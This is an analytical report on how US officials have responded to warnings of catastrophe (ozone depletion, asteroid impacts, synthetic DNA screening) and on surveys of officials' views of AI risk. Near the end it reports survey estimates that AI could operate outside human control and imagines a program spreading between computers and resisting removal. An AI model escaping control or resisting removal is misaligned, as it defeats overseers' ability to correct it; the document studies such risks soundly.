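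The NSA's two jobs, breaking codes and protecting systems, are in conflict again. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI research on breaking codes at the agency's request, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at significant findings. An early look would let it warn the operators of vulnerable systems, but would also give it weaknesses to exploit that nobody else knew about. Soghoian told Reuters that the plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. If so, a pause in the United States would mostly delay the people looking for flaws in order to fix them.

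## How governments have answered warnings of catastrophe

Unlike the warnings about broken codes, three others involved harm that could kill millions of people: gases that destroy the ozone layer, asteroids that could hit the Earth, and companies that make DNA to order. Governments have largely solved the ozone problem. They have found nearly all of the largest nearby asteroids but fewer than half of the medium-sized ones. The United States settled on enforceable rules for buying DNA only in November 2026.

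### Ozone: from a theory to a treaty

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal Nature that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage it. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they don't burn and hardly react with anything. But this stability also lets CFCs survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then breaks up ozone (O₃) in two steps:

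Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A single chlorine atom from a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules, because it is released at the end of each reaction cycle and can start another. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later estimated that unlimited use of CFCs would cause more than three million extra deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075.

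When scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, nobody had measured any loss, but the first response was quick. American shoppers began avoiding spray cans, and Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays in 1975. The National Academy of Sciences largely supported the theory in 1976, and in March 1978 the federal government banned CFCs in nearly all sprays. Sprays had accounted for roughly half of American CFC use. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or to other gases, some of which were cheaper.

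The CFCs in refrigerators and foam had no such easy substitutes, and progress stopped. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard, but it disputed the evidence. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, producers and users formed a lobby to oppose them, and the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse. Scientists' forecasts of the eventual ozone loss also fell from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, which gave officials a legitimate reason to worry less. DuPont largely gave up its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. Substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay extra unless a rule forced everyone to switch.

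In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent in a decade, which no model had predicted. Governments had signed a treaty in Vienna that March, but it set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. It also had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty to another American law, since a treaty would bind its European competitors too.

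Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years and 3 months after the warning. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. This was too little to stop some CFCs from building up, because they last about 100 years in the atmosphere and their emissions would have had to fall by about 85 per cent. But the treaty also required regular scientific reviews, and its members soon tightened it. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries, with at least $160 million for its first three years. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. The ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

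The EPA estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. The benefits would have exceeded the cost even if they were a hundred times smaller. The EPA also expected the United States to gain about $1.4 trillion even if it alone made the required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Most global problems are harder to negotiate because countries usually do better by leaving the expense to others.

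The ozone hole probably made the negotiators more willing to act, but they signed the treaty without proof of what had caused it. Scientists announced the decisive measurements linking the hole to CFCs two weeks later. Substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators weren't finished either, but the negotiators had a credible promise of them from a company that stood to profit. Some of those substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut back on them too.

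### Asteroids: a search without enough money

An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years and could kill a large part of humanity by filling the sky with dust and ruining harvests. In 1992, astronomers NASA had convened at Congress's request proposed a systematic search with six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. NASA did not build them. In 1994, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, giving legislators a visible example of a danger that no living person had experienced.

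*NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* traces NASA's first asteroid-search goal to legislation that the House science committee promoted in 1995. NASA adopted the goal in 1998, promising to find 90 per cent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It met the goal slightly late, by about 2011, at a cost of only a few million dollars in most years. Astronomers now believe they track more than 95 per cent of these asteroids, according to Julia Busiek of the University of California's newsroom.

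In December 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90 per cent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which are large enough to devastate a region. But it provided no money for the search (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). NASA was still spending only about $4 million a year on it in 2009. In 2014 the agency's inspector general (NASA OIG) found that one full-time employee was overseeing the whole programme.

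US spending on planetary defence had grown to about $20 million by 2012, helped by the Obama administration's plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, although that project had a different purpose. In February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, which may have helped raise spending to about $40 million in 2014 and $150 million in 2019.

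The extra money did not bring quick results. Astronomers had found 40 per cent of the asteroids over 140 metres by January 2019, and only 44 per cent by 2025, according to the space columnist Leonard David. At that pace they would need about another 70 years to reach 90 per cent. Smaller asteroids are much harder to find. One 140 metres wide reflects about a fiftieth as much sunlight as one a kilometre wide, and there are around 25,000 asteroids over 140 metres, compared with about 1,000 over a kilometre. Mainzer told Congress in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* (2025) that NASA had missed the deadline because nobody had yet deployed sensitive enough telescopes.

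Mainzer leads the design of NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will find asteroids by their heat instead of by reflected light. A funding shortage led NASA to postpone the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the telescope's expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The survey will take 10 to 12 years, so if the telescope launches in 2028, it would finish between 2038 and 2040. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the White House had proposed cutting NASA's total budget by a quarter.

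The risk from the delay is fairly low. An asteroid over 140 metres wide hits the Earth about once in 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact during a 20-year delay is roughly 1 in 1,000. Most places it could hit are ocean or thinly populated land. However, postponing the telescope to save money added $600 million to its cost.

No lobby opposes defending against asteroids, and NASA is clearly responsible for finding them, though David quotes a proposal to give planetary defence to the military's Space Command. A spacecraft could also deflect a dangerous asteroid if astronomers found it early enough. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The mission cost about $325 million.

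### The asteroid with a 3 per cent chance of impact

The asteroid warning system had its first serious public test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. A month later, astronomers estimated the chance of an impact in December 2032 at above 1 per cent, the threshold at which space agencies had agreed to issue a warning. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued one on 29 January. A second international group, which plans missions to deflect asteroids, decided to wait for better measurements.

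The estimate rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week, which is a normal pattern as measurements improve. Suppose an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 1.2 million kilometres long that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1 per cent. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Another measurement may then rule out the part of the line that includes the Earth, and the chance drops to zero. An official who didn't know this could have mistaken the rise for growing danger, or the fall for proof that the astronomers had exaggerated.

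Officials handled the asteroid well, but it was an easy case. They had a threshold, good evidence was only weeks away, and the only expense was telescope time. Astronomers expected the asteroid to be out of view from that spring until 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3 per cent by then, governments would have had to choose between starting an expensive mission that would probably prove unnecessary and waiting until only four years were left before the possible impact. NASA's *National Policy and Planning* lists a formal hazard assessment of 2024 YR4 dated January 2026, nearly a year after the danger to the Earth had passed.

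### Synthetic DNA: two decades of voluntary rules

Biologists can order DNA by sending a company the sequence of genetic letters they want. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and two colleagues in New York announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any live virus. Wimmer told the New York Times the work was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how the US government responded.

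In June 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church circulated a plan for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen every order by comparing it with the sequences of dangerous pathogens. The plan also covered equipment licences, a clearing house for suspicious orders, and funding. That December Congress instead made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law did not require companies to screen their orders, and it defined the virus so broadly that it might have included the harmless relative that doctors use as a vaccine.

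In June 2006 a Guardian reporter invented a company and had a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. By December the US government's biosecurity advisory board was calling for mandatory standards for screening DNA orders, and for federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that followed them. Officials set up a working group, which preferred voluntary guidelines because they would be easier to update and wouldn't need a regulator. The US health department published the guidelines in October 2010.

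Experts gave sensible reasons for caution, but neither of these was a good objection to the funding condition. The National Academies concluded in 2010 that scientists could not reliably predict from a sequence whether it would be dangerous. Other experts argued that making a virus took practical skills that a terrorist couldn't learn from a published sequence. But the voluntary guidelines already relied on lists of regulated pathogens, and the government could have required the researchers it paid to buy only from companies that checked those lists.

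Most large DNA suppliers screened orders voluntarily, but the cost of screening took up a larger share of the price as DNA got cheaper. If an expert's review of a suspicious order costs $50, it takes up 5 per cent of the price of a $1,000 order, but half if competition cuts that price to $100. A company that skips the review can undercut its careful rivals, which helps explain why many suppliers now want binding rules. In June 2026 their leaders and the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, whose organisers included the Foundation for American Innovation.

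Officials began to reconsider the guidelines in 2018, the year Canadian scientists published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The review lapsed, restarted in 2020 and produced new guidance in October 2023. That month President Biden ordered agencies to make screening a condition of federal research money. The requirement was due to begin on 26 April 2025, but President Trump revoked Biden's order that January. On 5 May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rules, and they took 18 months.

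Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, see a policy window opening. They count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. The increase shows growing attention, but the 18 include letters, strategies and bills that Congress never passed. Only one, the 2024 framework, set conditions for people who buy DNA.

The replacement policy of 5 November 2026 is considerably stricter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the policy's main provisions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 DNA letters. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run jobs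 that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not apply to privately funded buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world purchases at 30 to 40 per cent. If federally funded customers make three-quarters of American purchases, the policy directly covers between 23 and 30 per cent of the world market. It may also lead to screening of other orders, because a supplier that has to screen some may find it simpler to screen them all, but a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to screen any.

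The Chinese journalist 王方 (2026) summarises American specialists' reactions to the new US policy on synthetic DNA, as collected by *Science*, in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried about fragments too short for the screening requirement. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it covers only new machines and leaves open other ways of obtaining a pathogen. Stanford's Drew Endy doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", a condition similar to the one in the 2018 law on a backup for GPS.

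Congress could close the gap for private buyers, and bipartisan bills were before both chambers in November 2026. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening across the EU market in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and adoption is expected in 2027. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since 2024.

### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that governments might neglect rare catastrophes because people misjudge dangers they have never experienced and have no chance to learn from them. In the more familiar "tragedy of the commons", people ruin something they share, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more, but communities can see the damage and learn to set limits.

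Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect of rare catastrophes. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and rare catastrophes have no recent examples. People also become numb to large numbers, so a hundred times as many deaths doesn't prompt a hundred times as much concern. Finally, the threat of punishment or compensation claims fails if the disaster would destroy the courts, the culprits and the victims who might sue. Claims for more than a company owns also can't deter it further.

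Wiener's explanation for inaction, the lack of a recent example, fits synthetic DNA best. Nobody is publicly known to have killed anyone with a virus made from ordered DNA, and binding rules took more than two decades. The explanation fits ozone only in part, because the United States banned CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, although the treaty came afterward. It fits asteroids less well, because Congress acted on a danger without any human precedent, though the comet that hit Jupiter may have served as a substitute example.

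Numbness to large numbers of deaths is difficult to detect in these histories. NASA looked for the largest asteroids first and found most of them. Officials may have done this because large asteroids are the deadliest, or because they are the easiest to see.

The argument about liability has mixed support. DNA suppliers expect to survive most attacks that might involve their products, and the risk of blame helped persuade them to screen orders. Governments fund searches for asteroids even though nobody would be liable for an impact. The argument probably applies better to companies that create extreme risks than to governments that deal with natural ones.

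Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern with familiar dangers. DNA screening fits this expectation, since most of the pressure came from scientists, companies and security specialists. The ozone case does not, because shoppers were giving up spray cans before the federal government acted.

Wiener argues for acting early less because of uncertainty than because nobody could learn from a civilisation-ending disaster how to prepare better for the next one. Wiener also warns that badly chosen precautions can create new dangers. The CFC substitutes that warmed the climate are a mild example.

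### Six cases side by side

The next table compares the three warnings of catastrophe with the earlier cases of encryption, computer export controls and GPS. Some cases have two response lags because the first measure solved only part of the problem.

| Case | Response lag | Cost of acting | Organised opposition | Was a fix available? | Who was in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56-bit encryption | 19 years 7 months to the search for a replacement; 24 years 5 months to a new standard | Low in 1977, higher once banks had installed it | The NSA favoured a short key; banks later opposed withdrawal | Yes, longer keys | The standards bureau, later NIST |
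| Computer export controls | 20 months from the 1999 warning about clusters to a limit above their speed | Low for officials; strict limits cost manufacturers sales | Manufacturers opposed low limits | No agreed replacement for MTOPS, the measure of speed | Several departments and the President |
| GPS backup | 17 years to a law; over 25 years without a working national system | About $38 million a year to keep Loran-C | Little, but supporters were also weak | Yes, eLoran | Divided between departments |
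| Ozone | 3 years 9 months to the US spray ban; 13 years 3 months to the treaty | About $21 billion for the United States | Strong until 1986 | Yes for sprays, later for refrigerators | The EPA, with diplomats for the treaty |
| Asteroids | About 6 years from the 1992 report to NASA's first goal | A few million dollars a year at first; $1.6 billion for the new telescope | None, but other NASA projects competed for money | Yes for large asteroids; a better telescope needed for smaller ones | NASA |
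| Synthetic DNA | About 24 years from the poliovirus warning, or 20 from the advisory board's, to the 2026 policy | Modest per order, but a growing share of the price | Limited; many suppliers now want rules | Partly, since screening can miss some threats | Several offices, with NIST now testing the systems |

Officials did not respond consistently faster or slower to warnings of catastrophe than to other warnings. They responded fairly early to warnings about asteroids and ozone-depleting sprays, but took about as long to respond to warnings about DNA as to those about encryption. Cost doesn't explain the differences in speed either. The United States accepted a treaty with $21 billion in costs but closed a navigation network to save $38 million a year.

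A cheap remedy and a clearly responsible agency seem to have helped with CFC sprays and large asteroids. Encryption also had both in 1977, yet the responsible agency kept the short key for two decades. In the DNA case, a partial remedy existed almost from the start, but no agency had both the duty and the power to impose it. These explanations are plausible for individual cases, but the table does not establish them as general rules.

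Six cases can't establish such rules. The table compares four possible influences besides the type of warning. If each of these five factors had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Even a perfect pattern would be weak evidence. If the type of warning made no difference to speed, there would still be a 10 per cent chance that the three slowest cases were all of one type, because two of the 20 ways to pick three cases from six give that result.

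The three warnings of catastrophe were chosen because they include both success and failure, so the share of successes among them doesn't indicate the usual rate. The dates of the first responses are also open to dispute. Counting the 1998 White House order for a study as the first response to the danger to GPS would shorten that lag greatly, and counting the 2004 smallpox law would cut the lag for DNA to about two and a half years. All six histories centre on the United States, and the searches for asteroids and a GPS backup are unfinished. Synthetic DNA also partly belongs with the capability trends, because its price has fallen for decades.

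The list also cannot include a case in which officials failed to prevent a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

### Would officials act to save themselves?

This record could support two opposite conclusions about extreme risks. The hopeful one is that officials have a stronger reason to prevent them than to prevent moderate risks, which they often neglect because they have little to lose. A minister loses little personally from bank fraud or a failed phone network, but would die in a global catastrophe along with everybody else.

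The ozone case offers some support, because ultraviolet light harms people in rich countries as well as poor ones. President Reagan had operations for skin cancer in 1985 and 1987, and he backed the ozone treaty over the objections of some of his officials. No one has shown that the operations influenced his decision, and the treaty's very large benefits would have been reason enough to back it.

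A 1 per cent chance of dying gives an official the same selfish reason to act whether the danger threatens a hundred other people or eight billion. If a kilometre-wide asteroid strikes once in 500,000 years, the chance of an impact during a four-year term is 1 in 125,000, even before anyone has looked for one. Self-interest gives an official hardly any reason to spend money on the asteroid threat, although doing so may be a good investment for humanity. Self-interest can therefore be relied on only for dangers that officials believe are both deadly and fairly likely in their own lifetimes.

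The other conclusion is that the same failings affect both kinds of risk. A briefing by Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists short political horizons, slow bureaucracies, a lack of technical expertise and a failure of imagination, all of which could apply to either. An unprecedented danger would make some of these failings worse, because officials would have no past disaster to study, no routine to follow and often no department with the relevant experience. The long delay over DNA fits this account, but the early ban on CFC sprays does not, since officials restricted a profitable product because of damage that nobody had yet observed.

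The threat of nuclear war is the closest test of how leaders act when they might die themselves. Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis had that reason to be careful but, as MIRI reported, still made many poor decisions. Both sides eventually backed down, possibly because they feared dying. The crisis suggests that personal danger makes leaders try harder but does not make them competent.

The two conclusions differ most over what happens after officials believe a warning. If the main problem is that officials lack a personal stake, they should respond quickly once they believe a danger is deadly and likely. If the problem is how governments work, they will still be slow to provide money and authority. The response to asteroid 2024 YR4 doesn't show which conclusion is right, because it required little money or authority. A better test would be an unprecedented danger that leaders thought likely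 to kill them and could reduce only by giving up something valuable.

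## How officials perceive the two kinds of risk

Researchers have rarely asked officials why they neglect some dangers. Most of what psychologists know about how people perceive risk comes from studies of students and members of the public, which can suggest what officials might think but can't establish it.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and several colleagues asked four groups to judge how risky 30 activities and technologies were. The groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and professional risk assessors. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the professionals ranked it 20th. The professionals' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths each item caused in a year.

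All four groups also scored the items on nine qualities, such as whether people face the danger by choice and whether the harm is delayed. The groups largely agreed on these scores, and nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale. The professionals accepted that it was unfamiliar, hard to control and potentially catastrophic, but they didn't count these qualities as part of its risk.

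*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed a decade of research on how people judge risks. Most of the qualities that shape these judgments belong to one of two clusters: dread, which covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once, and unfamiliarity, which covers dangers that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread better predicts how risky people consider something and how strictly they want the government to regulate it.

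This should help experts who warn of catastrophe. People find a new pathogen both dreadful and unfamiliar. A bank code that gets cheaper to break is unfamiliar too, but few people dread it. An official who thinks like the League members would worry more about the pathogen, even if the average loss from each were the same.

Slovic's findings and Jonathan Wiener's argument that people neglect rare catastrophes can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Slovic's participants rated items on a list researchers gave them, whereas Wiener was describing dangers that don't come to mind because nobody remembers an example. An official may call a danger terrifying in a survey but rarely think about it otherwise.

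### Does the number of deaths matter?

Surveys and experiments give some support to Wiener's claim that people become numb to large numbers of deaths. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked members of the public how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 per cent among Americans and 40 per cent among Chinese participants. Their median estimates of the actual chance were 5 and 15 per cent.

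In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the other half. The comparison made the scale of extinction only slightly clearer. Suppose someone would put the city first at a 20 per cent chance of destruction, which means 200,000 deaths on average. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a chance of one in 40,000 gives the same average. The 9.5 per cent threshold is 3,800 times higher than that.

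Refusing to multiply in this way isn't necessarily a mistake. A cautious person might distrust any estimate as small as one in 40,000, and only one danger can be the highest priority. But the participants didn't follow their own thresholds either. When the researchers asked both halves to weigh preventing extinction against five issues, such as healthcare and education, the two halves gave almost the same answers. In a separate study, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by losses did not change people's priorities.

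The form of the question made more difference. About 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Agreeing with a statement doesn't force people to choose between priorities. If officials respond in the same way, an expert could convince them that a danger is more likely than they had thought without making it a higher priority for them.

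### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed comparing three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might have a very long future. He expected most people to think the opposite.

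Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

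Some participants answered other versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras instead of humans. In another, it left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and in a fourth, participants read that this future would be extremely good. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

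| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Very good long future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that people think mainly of the victims when they imagine a catastrophe, though the American sterilisation result could be due to chance. If only deaths count, the first 80 per cent of deaths matter four times as much as the last 20 per cent. A one-paragraph reminder about the future changed many answers, so these views seem easy to shift.

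People explicitly devoted to reducing the risk of human extinction consistently judged that outcome uniquely bad. An expert and a minister might therefore agree on the chance of a disaster but disagree about how much worse it would be if nobody survived. This disagreement may matter less in practice, because a minister who cares only about people alive today already has an excellent reason to prevent several billion deaths. It affects policy mainly when officials must choose between measures, such as a vaccine stockpile that would save many people in a pandemic and a remote refuge meant to keep a few alive through any disaster.

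### What policy people say in interviews

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports on interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for nonprofits or companies. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020, lasted 30 to 80 minutes, and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years.

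The interviewees didn't dismiss these dangers. Many thought that existing policies were inadequate and that governments would act only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior health expert predicted that "something's going to happen" and that the world would start taking pandemics seriously only then, when it would be too late. Covid-19 spread around the world a few months later.

Several blamed short-term incentives. The same expert said that public health agencies struggled to get steady funding because politicians treat each emergency as a freak event. An official with experience of international bodies said that civil servants there respond to instructions from member states, the 24-hour news cycle and agencies competing for the same budget, none of which gives them a reason to look for new risks.

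Other interviewees put the neglect down to a lack of time. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about their next task. If time is the problem, bringing an official a short, finished proposal may be enough, without any change in incentives. One interviewee had done nearly this, by helping a senior congressional aide change a few words in a directive so that a significant sum went to research on the ethics of one such risk. The interviewee said the member of Congress "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues", so the beliefs of a member's staff can matter more than the member's own.

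Vocabulary was another obstacle. A former government researcher hoped that, in three to five years, they could tell a four-star general they worked on existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Another interviewee said the term "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Even "preparedness" was a problem, because a finance ministry will ask what the money buys and what return it brings, and health officials had no standard answer.

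Milder words may get a proposal through a budget meeting, but they understate the danger. Nathan and Hyams suggest that speaking plainly about global catastrophe may win more public support, which governments would need for the hardest changes, such as limits on competition between countries.

The interviews support the view that government routines, rather than disbelief, are the main obstacle. But Nathan and Hyams recruited interviewees through trusted contacts and those contacts' own contacts, and they did not claim their results applied to all policy-makers. People who agree to spend an hour discussing catastrophe probably take it more seriously than their colleagues. The complaints about funding and time would also apply to an ageing payment code, so they can't explain why officials might treat the two kinds of risk differently.

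### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be bad rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

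These officials were most certain about harms they could already picture. Across the two surveys, 83 per cent expected more surveillance by 2050 and 69 per cent expected more misinformation. When asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers, about a quarter answered "don't know". Just over half felt they did not know enough to make decisions about AI, but 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

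Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes of the change, and attitudes may have shifted again since 2023. But the results suggest that officials' views of a technology can change within a year once they can try it themselves.

### The 2026 survey of national security professionals

The best current evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people to more than 70 questions. About 87 per cent were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half had worked for the Defense Department and a third for the Executive Office of the President.

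When respondents named the top three threats that advanced AI poses to national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries and 51 per cent included automated disinformation. Thirty-nine per cent named security flaws in AI systems, and the same share named the gradual handover of human decisions to AI. Many respondents therefore worried about both kinds of risk, but more of them worried about attackers becoming more capable than about humans losing control.

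Officials seem to notice one AI capability without seeing its danger. In the survey, 87 per cent agreed that AI can work out sensitive information from public or commercially available data, but only 6 per cent ranked this among the top three threats. For example, an enemy might find a secret base by combining job advertisements, delivery records and jogging routes. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested in its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), that a lack of technical expertise might partly explain the gap between these two figures.

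There are simpler explanations for this gap. The institute's web page for the survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, lists this ability as AI's main value to intelligence agencies, so many respondents may have seen it as a benefit. Each person could also choose only three threats, and the four most popular received two-thirds of all the choices. Someone who thought inference was the fourth most serious threat would look the same in the results as someone who thought it harmless. The gap shows that people can believe in a capability without making it a priority, but it doesn't show that the respondents misjudged it.

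### How likely did they think a catastrophe was?

IST defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least ten million people. About 40 per cent of respondents thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause one by 2050, and a quarter put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Forty per cent is a high share for people who work in national security, but most respondents still put the chance below 5 per cent.

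They were much more worried about losing control of AI. The median respondent saw a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent. According to IST's press release, 33 per cent of respondents expected this to happen, but the full report gives 33 per cent as the median probability.

These answers are consistent only if many respondents thought that AI could escape human control without killing ten million people. They may have imagined a serious but limited problem, such as a program that spreads between computers and resists removal. An expert who warns officials about "loss of control" should therefore explain what would happen next, because listeners may agree with the warning while picturing a much smaller problem than the expert does.

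Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. Since most respondents put the risk below 5 per cent, many of that 61 per cent must have been unwilling to accept even a small risk. This should reassure anyone who fears that officials ignore unlikely disasters. It is less clear that they would give anything up to reduce the risk, because the survey had no question about sacrificing a budget or a weapon.

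The survey also does not show whether officials would act to save themselves. Ten million people are about one in 800 of the world's population. If the deaths were spread evenly, a 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe would give each respondent about a one in 16,000 chance of dying in it by 2050. An official could therefore take the danger very seriously out of duty while having almost no selfish reason to prevent it.

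Respondents agreed most strongly about nuclear weapons, which people have dreaded for decades. About 96 per cent said that a human must make any decision to use them. The proposed ban on AI in mass surveillance had the least support, at 52 per cent. Local officials expected surveillance more than any other harm, but intelligence agencies rely on it, so people's jobs probably affect which uses of AI they are willing to give up.

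Respondents had little confidence in the government's ability to respond. Fifty-nine per cent named speed of response as a main weakness in defending against AI threats, and 48 per cent named laws and regulations. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Cybersecurity Dive reported that respondents worried that relying on the AI industry for expertise could let companies shape the rules. The foreword, by a retired Air Force general and IST's chief executive, argues that these professionals have largely reached the right judgement but that this hasn't been enough to move their institutions. The survey supports the claim of low confidence, but a survey of opinions can't show whether the respondents' judgement about AI is right.

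### How far to trust the survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of very powerful AI, funded the survey and was IST's partner in the project. The Forecasting Research Institute helped develop the questions and has long experience with questions of this kind. A funder with a cause can still influence which subjects a survey covers and which results come first in a press release, though its funding doesn't make the answers false.

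It matters more that about 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so their views may differ greatly from those of the typical general or budget official. According to the foreword, the number of respondents was meant to prevent bias in either direction, but surveying more people from the same unusual group does not make the sample more representative. Even with a random sample of 111, the true figure behind a result of 40 per cent could easily be anywhere from 31 to 49 per cent.

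The specialist sections had far fewer participants, and only 25 people answered the one on chemical and biological weapons. Seventy per cent of them said that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons or would do so within about three years. They disagreed about whether the hard part was designing a pathogen or making and spreading it.

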